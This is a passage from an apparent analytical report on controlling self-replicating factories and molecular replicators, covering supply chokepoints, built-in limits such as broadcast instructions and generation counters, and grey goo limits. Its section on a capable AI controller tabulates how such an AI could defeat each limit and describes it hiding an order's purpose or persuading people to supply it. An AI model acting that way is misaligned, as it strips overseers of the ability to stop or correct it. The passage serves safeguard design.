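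Nobody has built such a system. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet mass-produces, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year. Complicated products such as robots and chips might also limit growth more than energy does. But capable AI could presumably work on these problems, so energy may be a strong natural limit only during the first few years of rapid growth.

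### Whether anyone could withhold energy

Energy is a control point only if someone can deny it to a particular factory. The company that runs the local grid knows how much electricity each large customer uses and can disconnect one within minutes. A factory can't store much electricity, so cutting it off takes effect faster than cutting off the supply of any machine part.

New grid connections are even easier to refuse. A large factory usually needs its own transformers to lower the voltage, and American buyers have recently had to wait two years or more for the biggest ones. But a transformer is mostly wire wound around a steel core, so an automated industry could probably make its own much sooner than it could make advanced chips.

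The owner could instead generate power off the grid. The AI company xAI, for example, used gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis when the grid could not supply enough power. Fuel is then the input to watch. A factory that uses 100 megawatts would burn about 1,000 tons of coal a day, so a one-year stockpile would be 365,000 tons, which is much harder to hide than a few boxes of chips or magnets. A gas-fired factory depends on a pipeline that the supplier can shut off. But many countries produce coal and gas, and a factory next to a mine could get its fuel without a public railway or pipeline.

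A factory powered by on-site solar panels can't be shut down by withholding fuel. At a sunny site, where sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, panels that are 20% efficient would yield about 40 watts per square metre. The 100-megawatt factory would need 2.5 square kilometres of them. To run through a 14-hour night, it would also need batteries that hold about 1,400 megawatt-hours. Alternatively, it could run only by day and produce less.

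Once the solar panels are in place, an outsider could cut off the power only by force. A government could try to stop the owner from buying the panels, and China makes more than 80% of the world's supply. But ordinary solar farms buy the same panels in huge numbers, and each panel lasts 25 years or more. A factory that could make its own panels would no longer depend on this supply.

Solar power makes a factory harder to stop but harder to hide, because 2.5 square kilometres of panels are easy to spot in satellite images. The images can't show whether the panels supply a replicating factory or a town, so an inspector would still have to find out.

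### Ore, land and bulk materials

Poorer ore would do little to slow an automated economy, since mining is only about 1% of its output in Binder's account. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment as now, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. The same increase for iron, gold and other metal ores would lower it to 0.64.

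A solar system built to Binder's design and supplying 100 terawatts, more than five times what the world uses now, would need about 88 million tons of copper. Known deposits that could be mined profitably contain 980 million tons. Minor ingredients would run short first. The system would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, but seawater also contains iodine, and Binder expects that other designs could do without caesium.

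A factory needs metal despite this small share of output, just as it needs chips. But dozens of countries mine iron ore, and scrapyards hold a great deal of steel and copper, so nobody could withhold enough ore or scrap to stop a determined buyer.

Mines are more useful for detection. Producing a ton of copper takes about 200 tons of rock. An industry that built a million tons of machinery a year, 5% of it copper, would have to process 10 million tons of rock a year. If the industry doubled every year, the amount of rock would too, and satellite images would show the pits and waste heaps growing.

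An industry that bought its copper instead would be harder to notice at first, because its 50,000 tons would be only about 0.2% of what the world mines in a year. Traders would certainly notice once it needed about 7%, but that would be after five doublings, when the industry was already 32 times as large.

Governments can refuse permission to build on their own land, which works well against a single company in a single country but less well if other countries want the factories. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be so profitable that some country would eventually allow it.

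Large plants such as steel mills and aluminium smelters take months or years to build and are easy to see, but an observer can't tell from their size how they operate. In 2011 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced that it would install a million robots by 2014. CSET reports that it had only 40,000 by 2016, and that outsiders find it hard to check such claims without visiting the factories. Satellite images could not have shown the shortfall, so an inspector would need to know how many people work at a plant and how fast it makes new machines, as well as how large it is.

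### Detection and denial

Governments could find a fast-growing industry by its electricity demand, mines and new buildings, which are the easiest signs to see. They could then cut off its chips, machine tools or grid connection, which are the easiest inputs to withhold. They would have to act early, because a large industry is more likely to have its own stocks and suppliers.

They would also have to cooperate. The United States has the most influence over AI chips, China over magnets, and Japan and Germany over precision machine tools. Each could use its control point to slow the others' factories, but would probably not use it to slow its own.

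The table rates each candidate on the five tests from the discussion of chips. The ratings are rough judgements. Unless otherwise noted, the time ratings assume that the owner has not prepared for a cut-off.

| Candidate | Essential | Hard to replace | Few suppliers | Easy to see and count | Time until a cut-off takes effect | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | When new, but not after resale | Years if the owner can use existing chips | Denial, if early |
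| Precision bearings | Yes | Partly | No | No | Months | Neither |
| Reducers and roller screws | For most robots | Partly | Yes, for now | No | Months for new robots, years for existing ones | Denial, for a few years |
| Rare-earth magnets | For light, strong motors | Partly | Yes | Partly, through licences | Weeks, or years with a stockpile | Brief denial |
| Precision machine tools | Yes | Yes, at first | Fairly few | Partly | Months for growth, decades for existing production | Denial, if early |
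| Grid electricity | Until the factory has its own power | No | Usually one local company | Yes | Minutes | Both |
| Coal and gas | Only without grid or solar power | Partly | Few by pipeline, otherwise many | Yes | Days to months | Detection, sometimes denial |
| Solar panels | Only for factories that rely on them | Partly | Mostly one country | Yes, but not their purpose | Decades for existing panels | Detection |
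| Ore and bulk metals | Yes | No, because of scrap | No | Mines are, purchases are not | Months | Detection |
| Land and large plants | Yes | Yes | One government in each country | Yes, but not how they operate | At once for new sites | Detection, and denial within one country |

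## Limits designed into the replicating machine

Designers can make a replicating factory depend on something they control, or make it stop after a certain amount of copying. This gives them more options than governments, which can withhold only what the factory happens to need. Engineers have proposed several such design limits since the 1980s. Nobody has tested any of them on a replicating factory, because nobody has built one, but biologists have tried similar limits in living things.

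### Keeping the instructions outside

Von Neumann's machine and living cells carry their own instructions, but the building machines in a "broadcast architecture" store none. A central computer sends commands to all of them at once, and they stop when the commands stop. Drexler proposed this for molecular machines in 1992, and Merkle took up the idea in *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing* (1995). Freitas and Merkle recount that Merkle called the builders "gutless wonders" because they can follow little more than a command to move an arm slightly to the left.

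Freitas and Merkle consider this design "inherently safe" because a builder can do nothing on its own. They add that this is clearest when the central computer is a large machine under people's direct control. They compare the builders to ribosomes, which make whatever protein a cell's messenger molecules describe. In one experiment they cite, researchers blocked a single type of messenger and cut production of its protein by 98%.

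The builders must also stop when they lose the signal, rather than carry on with the last command. The rules of the televised robot contest *BattleBots* require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second of losing the transmitter's signal. A factory with a furnace full of molten metal could not stop that abruptly, so it would have to store at least the instructions for a safe shutdown.

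A builder with enough memory could defeat the broadcast architecture by recording the commands and replaying them. Memory takes up valuable space in a molecular machine, which is one reason to leave it out. But Sitaker (2016), in the personal note *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, notes that a cheap Raspberry Pi computer already has a gigabyte of memory. The instructions for NASA's lunar factory would need only 34 times as much. Factory designers would therefore have to deliberately leave memory out of the machines and every later copy. They would also have to encrypt the commands so that nobody else could take over the machines with another transmitter.

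### Leaving out an essential part

A designer can also make a factory unable to produce some essential part. Drexler compared such a system to a blacksmith's tools, which can make a duplicate set only if a blacksmith supplies the skill and muscle. Freitas and Merkle report Drexler's view that exponential manufacturing is safe if every system lacks something it would need to replicate by itself.

At 90% closure, a factory makes 90% of its own parts by weight and imports the rest, so each ton of imported parts yields ten tons of factory. The owner still gets most of the benefit of self-replication, and the supplier can limit growth by limiting imports.

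Biologists have built this kind of dependence into bacteria. Freitas and Merkle describe a species designed to treat disease in the gut. Researchers removed its gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The gut supplies thymidine, but outside it the bacteria die within 72 hours. This is good evidence that dependence on an outside ingredient can contain a replicator that can't redesign itself, but a factory's owner might be able to change the factory's design.

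How hard that would be depends on why the factory needs the part. If its vacuum tubes don't work without tungsten, the owner has to find another suitable metal or a different kind of electronics. But if the designer has simply added a lock that opens with an electronic key from the supplier, the owner can build the next copy without the lock.

### Ellery's two kill switches

Ellery and Eiben apply this idea to the proposed lunar replicator that uses vacuum tubes instead of chips. In their 2019 paper, they compare the replicator's several layers of protection to the way a navy defends its ships against aircraft at different ranges. Two of the layers are "kill switches" that cut off materials.

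Cutting off either of two supplies would limit what the factory can make. The first is salt from Earth, which provides sodium and chlorine. Without it, the factory could not make transparent glass, silicone oils or one of the alloys it uses for motor magnets, or renew the molten salt in which it extracts metals. The second is a central supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, mined from the remains of asteroids near the Moon's south pole. Without these, the factory could not make tool steel, another type of magnet or the electron-emitting parts of its vacuum tubes.

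Cutting off the salt supply would stop new factories much sooner than old ones, because factories recycle the chlorine they get from salt. A factory that lost 2% of its chlorine a year would still have half after 34 years, but a new factory would need a full supply at the start.

The owner might also get around both switches by changing the design. The chemical appendix in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a copy of NASA's study, lists chlorine and several sodium compounds among the substances the factory would make from lunar soil. The factory would also use silicon chips, so it would not need the four asteroid metals. Nobody has shown that NASA's design would work, but it suggests where an owner who had lost both supplies would look for replacements.

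Someone also has to control the polar mine. People running it remotely from Earth could close it, but if the replicating machines ran it, they would be supplying themselves. Ellery and Eiben also warn that central supply points would become traffic bottlenecks as the number of factories grew, which would give the owner a reason to open more supply points. They accept that the switches are specific to their lunar machine and that withholding salt would not work on Mars.

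### Counting generations

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a counter for machines similar to the telomeres that limit cell division. Telomeres are protective stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes. They shorten with each division, and cells stop dividing when their telomeres become too short. Human cells in a laboratory usually divide only about 50 times.

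The machine's instruction memory would have a tail of blank memory cells. Before building a copy, the machine would physically remove one cell from its own tail, then give the copy a tail of the same reduced length. When the tail ran out, neither machine could replicate. Removing a physical component is more robust than lowering a number in software. Ellery explains in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* that the designers would set the tail's length based on how many generations they needed.

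A limit on generations does not limit the number of machines unless each machine can build only a certain number of copies per generation. If every machine builds r copies in each generation and all the machines keep working, the population after n generations is:

P = (1 + r)ⁿ

The table shows the result of a 13-generation limit, starting from one machine.

| Copies built by each machine per generation | Machines after 13 generations |
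|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 67 million |
| 10 | 35 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the last row, the original machine could keep building first-generation copies forever without breaking the rule. If each machine could instead build only two copies, but there were no limit on generations, the population could double forever. Freitas and Merkle therefore argue that neither limit is a complete safeguard without the other.

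Ellery would allow two copies per generation, which requires a second counter to stop the machine from building a third copy. If that counter failed, the machine could replicate without restraint, which Ellery compares to cancer. As a last defence, the memory would contain a computer virus that starts if the machine begins a third copy. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they could only reproduce their own settings, leaving the machine unable to do its work. But the virus would need its own way of counting, because a faulty second counter might also fail to trigger it.

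A simpler design would avoid the second counter by removing a cell for every copy instead of every generation. Copying would then turn one machine with k cells into two with k − 1 cells each, so a machine and its descendants could never number more than 2ᵏ. With 20 cells the limit is about a million, however fast the machines work.

Ellery accepts that the tail would be reliable with one copy per generation, but prefers two because the population would reach 1.5 million machines in 13 generations instead of 20 or 21. This advantage disappears if a machine builds its copies one after the other. Thirteen generations would then take as long as building 26 copies in sequence, so the simpler one-copy design would be faster.

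The proposed memory is also very bulky. Ellery would store each bit in a small magnetic ring, because a lunar factory could make the rings from local materials. Ellery puts the density of such memory in the 1960s at about a million bits per cubic metre. At that density, NASA's 272 billion bits would fill about 272,000 cubic metres, or more than 100 Olympic swimming pools. Ellery's replicator would therefore need much shorter instructions or much denser memory, although the tail itself needs only a few dozen cells.

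A physical tail protects well against random errors, but it depends on the parent giving its copy a tail of the right length. A factory that can make memory cells can make a longer tail if its instructions change.

### Building all the replicators in one place

The most drastic proposal in Ellery and Eiben is to have one central factory build all the machines and never to copy that factory. Eiben had earlier suggested this for EvoSphere, a planned system in which robot designs would evolve. Designs could combine freely in software, but only one "birth clinic" could turn them into robots. Closing the clinic would end reproduction, although the existing robots would keep working.

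Ellery and Eiben reject central production as impractical for the Moon because it gives up exponential growth. That loss matters far more for an ambitious project than for a modest one. A central factory that built 1,000 robots a year would have made 10,000 after ten years, while a single replicator that doubled every year would have become about 1,000. After 20 years, there would be about a million replicators, compared with 20,000 factory-built robots.

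One compromise is to make only the difficult parts centrally. Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk*, an online discussion of molecular machines, estimates that a machine that assembles ready-made blocks needs about a tenth as many functions as one that also makes them. A replicator that could also build the block-making equipment might need 100 times as much machinery. If the central factory kept that equipment, the replicators would be simpler to build and would depend on the factory for every copy.

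Sitaker suggests two other ways to break up the process. Machines of type A could make only type B, and type B only type A. An owner who had the instructions or materials for just one type could make as many as needed, but growth would be exponential only if both types were made at once. A person could also complete one essential step by hand, such as installing a fuse in each new robot. Sitaker would not choose digging as the manual step, because it is the step most likely to damage buildings or hurt someone, and so the most worth automating.

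### Von Tiesenhausen's control system

*Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, a NASA memorandum (Von Tiesenhausen, 1982), describes a controller for a whole field of replicating factories that share a site. The controller tracks the number of factories, regulates their growth and stops it when the field reaches its planned capacity. It also reprograms any factory whose instructions contain copying errors.

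Each factory runs its own production, but the original factory keeps the supervisory program and the plan for the field, and passes on only the programs that its copies need for their own work. The factories also share a central power supply, so if one kept replicating, the controller could stop it by cutting off its electricity. After finishing its copies, a factory could dismantle the equipment it had used to make them and reuse the parts. Von Tiesenhausen suggests this for efficiency, but the factory would also take longer to start replicating again.

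The memorandum distinguishes three kinds of control. The first keeps the factory's internal processes in balance, and the second responds to foreseeable changes in its surroundings. The third, an optional "intelligent" system, would learn, make decisions and solve unforeseen problems. Von Tiesenhausen would place it only at the highest level of organisation and block its access to the factories' internal controls, so that it could not interfere with their vital functions or give them conflicting orders.

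This is a plan for running factories smoothly, not for containing factories that resist control. The controller can correct a copying error in one factory, but an error in its own program could affect every factory in the field. The controller would also have to distinguish faulty instructions from a badly made part, which reprogramming can't repair. Von Tiesenhausen ends by asking where in the system people would intervene and how.

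### Fixed software and protected instructions

Besides fixing the neural networks so that they cannot learn, Ellery and Eiben would let the machines receive messages but not send them to one another, which would prevent them from pooling their computing power. In the only test of fixed networks so far, Ellery's group steered a small robot with two artificial neurons. The test showed that a fixed circuit can control a simple movement, but not that it can run a mine or prevent unwanted replication.

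A mining robot changes the ground as it digs, so a stored map soon goes out of date. NASA's team expected that its robots would have to recognise new obstacles and judge which routes were safe, and estimated that each would need about 500 million bits of memory to do so. A neural network can also adapt when its connections are fixed. Large language models normally keep theirs fixed during use, yet they can follow new instructions and solve unfamiliar problems.

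Ellery and Eiben briefly consider letting machines learn or evolve within limits, but doubt that designers could control the process fully. They warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it gives people a false sense of safety.

Error-correcting codes can keep the instructions for any limits the designers choose intact from one generation to the next. Freitas and Merkle describe an additional safeguard in which the machine calculates a check number from its instructions before building a copy. If the result is wrong, construction stops or the machine marks itself for disposal. Plant breeders have tried to build a comparable block on reproduction into genetically modified crops to keep the crops' genes from spreading to neighbouring fields. Freitas and Merkle report that early "terminator" seeds had only limited success.

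Checking the instructions does not reveal faults in the tools that carry them out, and one generation can pass those faults on to the next. If the tool that shortens a generation counter were misaligned, it could fail to shorten the counter and then help build equally misaligned tools. The designers would have to inspect the counter itself to catch this. Neither codes nor check numbers would stop someone who could write new instructions, because that person could also calculate a matching check number.

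### When the controller is a capable AI

Freitas and Merkle argue that designers could combine dozens of safeguards and make a malfunction as unlikely as they wished. Their argument holds when accidents disable each safeguard independently. If each of five safeguards failed once in 100 cases, all five would fail at once in one case in ten billion. But an AI that could rewrite a factory's instructions might remove several safeguards in a single revision.

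The table shows what an AI that wanted to continue replication would have to do.

| Limit | What it rests on | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Builders without enough memory | Take over the transmitter, or add memory to the next copy |
| A supplied part or element | Physics and outside supply | Find a substitute or another supplier |
| A generation counter in software | Software | Change a number |
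| A physical generation counter | A part that the factory makes | Build a longer tail |
| Central production | Equipment that the replicators lack | Build a second centre |
| Fixed control circuits | Parts that the factory makes | Build different circuits |
| Error correction | Software | Write new instructions with valid codes |

In a replicating factory, the instructions determine the shape of every part, including physical limits such as counters and fixed circuits. An AI that can change the instructions can leave these limits out of the next generation, even if it can't alter the machines that already exist, so building a limit into hardware rather than software is not enough to protect it. The limits most likely to survive are those that depend on something the factory cannot make or obtain for itself.

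Even these limits may only delay a capable AI. It could look for ways to do without the missing element and test them in simulation. It would still have to build and try out the new parts, which could take a long time if they needed a different mine or chemical plant. If people noticed, they could use that time to find out what the factory was doing and shut it down.

An AI might also persuade people to supply what it lacked. It could offer them money, hide the purpose of an order or convince the owner that a limit was no longer necessary. Requiring a worker to install a fuse by hand is a weak safeguard if the worker does whatever the AI asks. The engineer Evan Malone, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, asks whether a factory in which people carry out an AI's commands would be more or less self-replicating than one in which people command robots. Safety depends on whether people can refuse the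 AI's commands. It would help if the supplier did not profit from the factory's growth and had to approve each shipment separately.

The computers that run the AI could be the supplied part. If the AI ran in a data centre that the factory could not build, people could switch it off there. This would be a broadcast architecture with an AI as the broadcaster, so it would protect people only if they, rather than the AI, controlled the data centre and its connection to the factory. The factory would still need some local computers because robots have to react quickly, and the AI might use them to store a simpler controller that could continue replication without it. To prevent this, designers would have to keep the local computers too weak to direct replication, which gets harder as AI needs less computing power for the same work.

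## Runaway replication by molecular machines

"Runaway replication" is replication that continues against the wishes of the people responsible, who cannot stop it in time. The best-known fear of it is about machines smaller than bacteria, not factories. This fear became famous as "grey goo" after Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, about machines that would build things molecule by molecule.

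### Drexler's scenario

Drexler imagined a "molecular assembler", a box smaller than a cell with tiny arms that would add atoms, or small groups of atoms, to whatever it was building. With the right instructions, it could build another assembler. Short arms can move back and forth quickly, so Drexler assumed the machine could place a million atoms a second. A replicator made of a billion atoms would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Freitas and Merkle quote his calculation that one replicator in a bottle of chemicals would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and that they would weigh a ton in less than a day.

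Those 68 billion replicators would together weigh little more than a milligram if they consisted mostly of carbon. They would reach a ton about eight hours later. If no resource ran out, they would outweigh every living thing on Earth about 12 hours after that.

Replicators in a bottle would stop copying themselves when the chemicals ran out, but Drexler worried about ones that could feed on almost anything outdoors. Artificial "bacteria" might blow around like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", and artificial "plants" might crowd out real ones with leaves that no animal could eat. He thought a laboratory accident could start this.

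The scenario depends on four claims:

- Someone can build a machine of this size that copies itself.
- The machine can get all its materials and energy from its natural surroundings.
- It copies itself within minutes or hours.
- Nobody notices it in time to stop it.

### Food and distance

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gave the first detailed estimate of what would limit such machines. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas assumed that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take 100 seconds to copy itself. The world's living things weigh about 5 trillion tons, and 23% of that is carbon. With no other limits, the replicators could turn all this carbon into copies of themselves in about two hours.

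Self-replicating machines would have to spread across the biosphere before they could destroy all of it. Machines that drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, but only 40 minutes if someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites. An accident in one laboratory therefore could not destroy the biosphere within days, although a deliberate release at many sites might.

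The replicators would gain little from consuming rock, which contains hardly any usable energy and only about 0.03% carbon. Living things supply both energy and carbon. The plants on a typical square metre of land contain about ten times as much chemical energy as that land receives from the sun on a clear day.

Living things are a poor source of some other elements. The molecular machines that engineers had designed by 2000 were 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, but the human body is only 0.2% sulphur. Freitas calculates that this shortage could make replication up to 41 times slower. This is a weak safeguard, since another design might need less sulphur.

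Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a machine that consumed a single uniform material, such as the asphalt in roads or the rubber in tyres. Such a machine would be simpler than one that had to consume every kind of plant and animal, and passing vehicles would spread it.

### Waste heat

The heat that replicators give off sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. This assumption is reasonable, since plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

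The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and it must become warmer to radiate more. If E is the heat from the last doubling of the replicators, the shortest time that doubling can take without pushing the Earth above temperature T is:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and P is the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The table shows Freitas's results, converted to everyday units, for two levels of waste heat.

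| Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 92°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

In the last row of the table, the replicators give off enough heat to boil water and start cooking the material they consume. They would also make more mistakes, because the heat shakes the parts that position the atoms.

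In the 19°C case, replicators would have to slow down to limit warming. They could double at full speed until they weighed about 50 million tons in total, which would take less than two hours if they were already spread around the world. They would then weigh only 0.001% as much as all living things, but their waste heat would equal almost 30% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To avoid further warming, they would have to keep their total waste heat constant as their numbers doubled, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

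The usually quoted figure comes from the top row of the table. Freitas concludes that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by only 4°C, and he thought climate scientists would notice that warming at once. Ellery cites this as a warming of at least 4°C within two years, but slower replicators would cause less warming.

The 20-month estimate is probably too long. Freitas's results imply that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter. But the 100 megajoules is meant to apply to each kilogram of finished replicators, and the last doubling would produce a mass of replicators only about a ninth that of living matter. Freitas also estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. With the smaller mass of replicators, the last doubling would take about two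 months at 4°C, and all the doublings that heat slows down would take about four months in total, so people would still have months to respond.

Replicators could avoid warming the planet noticeably by working more slowly, but plants would then have time to grow back. Freitas estimates that the machines would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth. Consuming the biosphere at such rates would take years, during which people could find the machines by sampling soil and water.

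These results depend on how wasteful the machines are, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Drexler had calculated that very efficient chemistry might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and thought that a machine able to digest many kinds of living tissue would be especially wasteful.

### Replicators that live on air

Freitas also considered "grey dust", machines that would float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Waste heat would hardly limit them, because most of the sunlight they used would have warmed the Earth anyway. Their number would grow exponentially until they shaded one another.

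In Freitas's main example, each machine is about half a micrometre across, including a graphite shield against ultraviolet light, and copies itself in 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the copies could block 1% of sunlight in 1.85 days and nearly all of it in two days, if we ignore the time they need to spread. Instruments that measure sunlight could detect the 1% loss, which would leave about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas suggests better dust sensors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final density. At the same growth rate, that would still give only 14 hours' warning.

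His proposed defence is a fleet of tiny, non-replicating machines that drag fine nets through the air. A million depots would each release 88 kg of these machines, and the fleet would take about 24 hours to sweep the whole atmosphere once. Even with the better sensors, the sky would darken before the first sweep was over. The nets could still catch up afterwards, because the dust would no longer be growing exponentially, but only if people had built the fleet in advance.

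This example fits poorly with Freitas's conclusion that every scenario he examined allows early detection and an effective defence. But grey dust would be one of the hardest replicators to build. It would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the air contains very little else, and Freitas thought this would be very difficult. Someone would also have to release it in many places for it to darken the sky in two days.

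### Factories instead of free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed anything like an artificial bacterium. That year he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Its main point, as Drexler (2004) explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, is that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to make things. So nobody has a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

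A replicator operating outdoors would have to find and digest food, protect itself from the weather and carry a computer with all its instructions, whereas a factory can get purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. Drexler now pictured a desktop machine with a fan and rubber feet that would stay in place like a printer.

Such a factory might still be a replicator, able to make another factory, and the number of factories could grow exponentially. But each would stop when its owner stopped supplying it. It would also be very unlikely to turn into grey goo by accident, because a fault would be very unlikely to enable it to make its own supplies from natural materials.

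Drexler calls grey goo an "obsolete distraction", although he and the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) both acknowledge that the laws of physics don't forbid it. He says he should have given it a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He is mainly concerned about what people would choose to do with molecular manufacturing, including making powerful weapons that don't replicate.

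This is a good argument that an accident is unlikely, but commercial incentives would not stop someone who wanted to cause a disaster. Desktop factories might even give that person the tools to build a dangerous replicator.

Freitas had already considered such an attack, in which the replicators would first multiply as quietly as possible, then stop replicating and start destroying. Defenders would have the advantage during the first stage, because they could prepare large numbers of machines in advance and disabling a machine takes less effort than building one. To find the replicators in time, defenders might have to inspect the cells of every plant and animal on Earth. Freitas calculates that checking each cell about once a year would take 10²¹ microscopic monitors. The monitors would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, but they would have to enter every living thing,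 and people would have to trust whoever controlled them.

### The safety guidelines of 2000

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, drew up safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology in 1999 and 2000. It partly followed the example of biologists, who had adopted rules for their own work on genetically modified organisms in the 1970s. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to write the guidelines, list their main requirements:

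- Artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- They should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on broadcast instructions.
- Designers should limit how far replicators can multiply, and should make them traceable.
- Developers should share manufacturing technology only with responsible groups that agree to the guidelines, but need not restrict the finished products in the same way.

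The guidelines also recommend encrypting a replicator's instructions so that any copying error scrambles all of them. A mutant would then be unable to build anything.

The guidelines were voluntary. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company where both Freitas and Merkle worked, endorsed them in June 2000. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought them perhaps "a bit too cautious", but noted that the field could relax them later, as biologists had done with theirs. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

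Freitas wanted governments to go further, with an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, satellites to watch for unusual hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences. Some people wanted to give up molecular nanotechnology altogether. Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups that might develop defences.

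### Whether anyone could build them

The most famous critic of molecular assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, since they would also be made of atoms, and that the atoms they were moving would stick to them.

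*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which the two men argued about whether such machines could work. Drexler replied that he had never proposed using fingers to move individual atoms. He said an assembler would move a reactive molecule into position, and its atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes also build complicated molecules without fingers.

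Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water. Living things cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals, so a water-based assembler could not make them either. An assembler that worked without water would need a chemistry that nobody had developed.

Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. He argued that a machine that controlled exactly where molecules met could prevent most unwanted reactions, and calculated that it could perform about a million reliable steps a second. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but expected that it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably would probably make up "a very, very short list".

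The main issue is how long that list is, and the letters do not settle it. Drexler showed that Smalley's objection about fingers was irrelevant, but he had calculations rather than a working machine. Smalley gave good reasons to expect that assemblers would be difficult to build, but he did not prove them impossible. Freitas and Merkle add that his objections apply to building things by positioning molecules, not to self-replication. Even a replicator that worked only in water could be dangerous, as harmful bacteria are.

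Later critics questioned the machinery as well as the chemistry. The physicist Richard Jones argued that rigid gears and conveyors are poorly suited to the molecular scale because surfaces there stick together strongly and surrounding molecules constantly jostle every part. Cells use soft components that take advantage of this motion. In the study Congress had requested, the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become.

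Experiments have shown that the simplest steps are possible. In 1989 researchers at IBM used a scanning tunneling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back.

These experiments are still very far from an assembler. An instrument that placed one atom a second would need more than two years to build Freitas's smallest replicator. If a single misplaced atom could ruin the machine, a replicator that built two copies of itself could make no more than about one error in 100 million placements. A more error-tolerant design could work with less accuracy, but nobody has produced a complete design and tested it.

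Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when anyone might develop it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, August 2024) still described it as at an early stage, with uses mostly in a few specialised fields.

### Living cells as evidence

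Bacteria show that very small machines can copy themselves from ordinary materials. The fastest divide in 15 to 20 minutes, about as quickly as the replicator that Drexler imagined. If a single bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes without limit, as the grey goo scenario assumes of replicators, they would outweigh all life on Earth in about 34 hours.

Bacteria have had billions of years to replicate out of control and have not done so. They run out of food, other organisms eat them, and viruses kill them. Each species can digest only certain substances and needs a suitable temperature and acidity. In parts of the ocean, a shortage of iron alone limits the growth of plankton. A machine that used the same nutrients would face many of the same shortages.

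But this evidence is only partly reassuring. Evolution proceeds by small changes to organisms that already work, so it has not tried every possible replicator. An artificial one might have no natural predators and might contain materials that no enzyme can break down. Life has also transformed the planet before, though over millions of years rather than days. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms.

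Cells also show that replicators can be useful and fairly safe. Freitas and Merkle point out that people have lived with them throughout history, eat them every day and have used engineered bacteria to make insulin since 1982. They see every reason to expect this success to continue. That seems too confident, given that plague bacteria killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century. Insulin-making bacteria are also easier to control than a machine designed to survive in the wild would be, because they grow poorly outside their tanks.

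### Whether advanced AI could reach this stage

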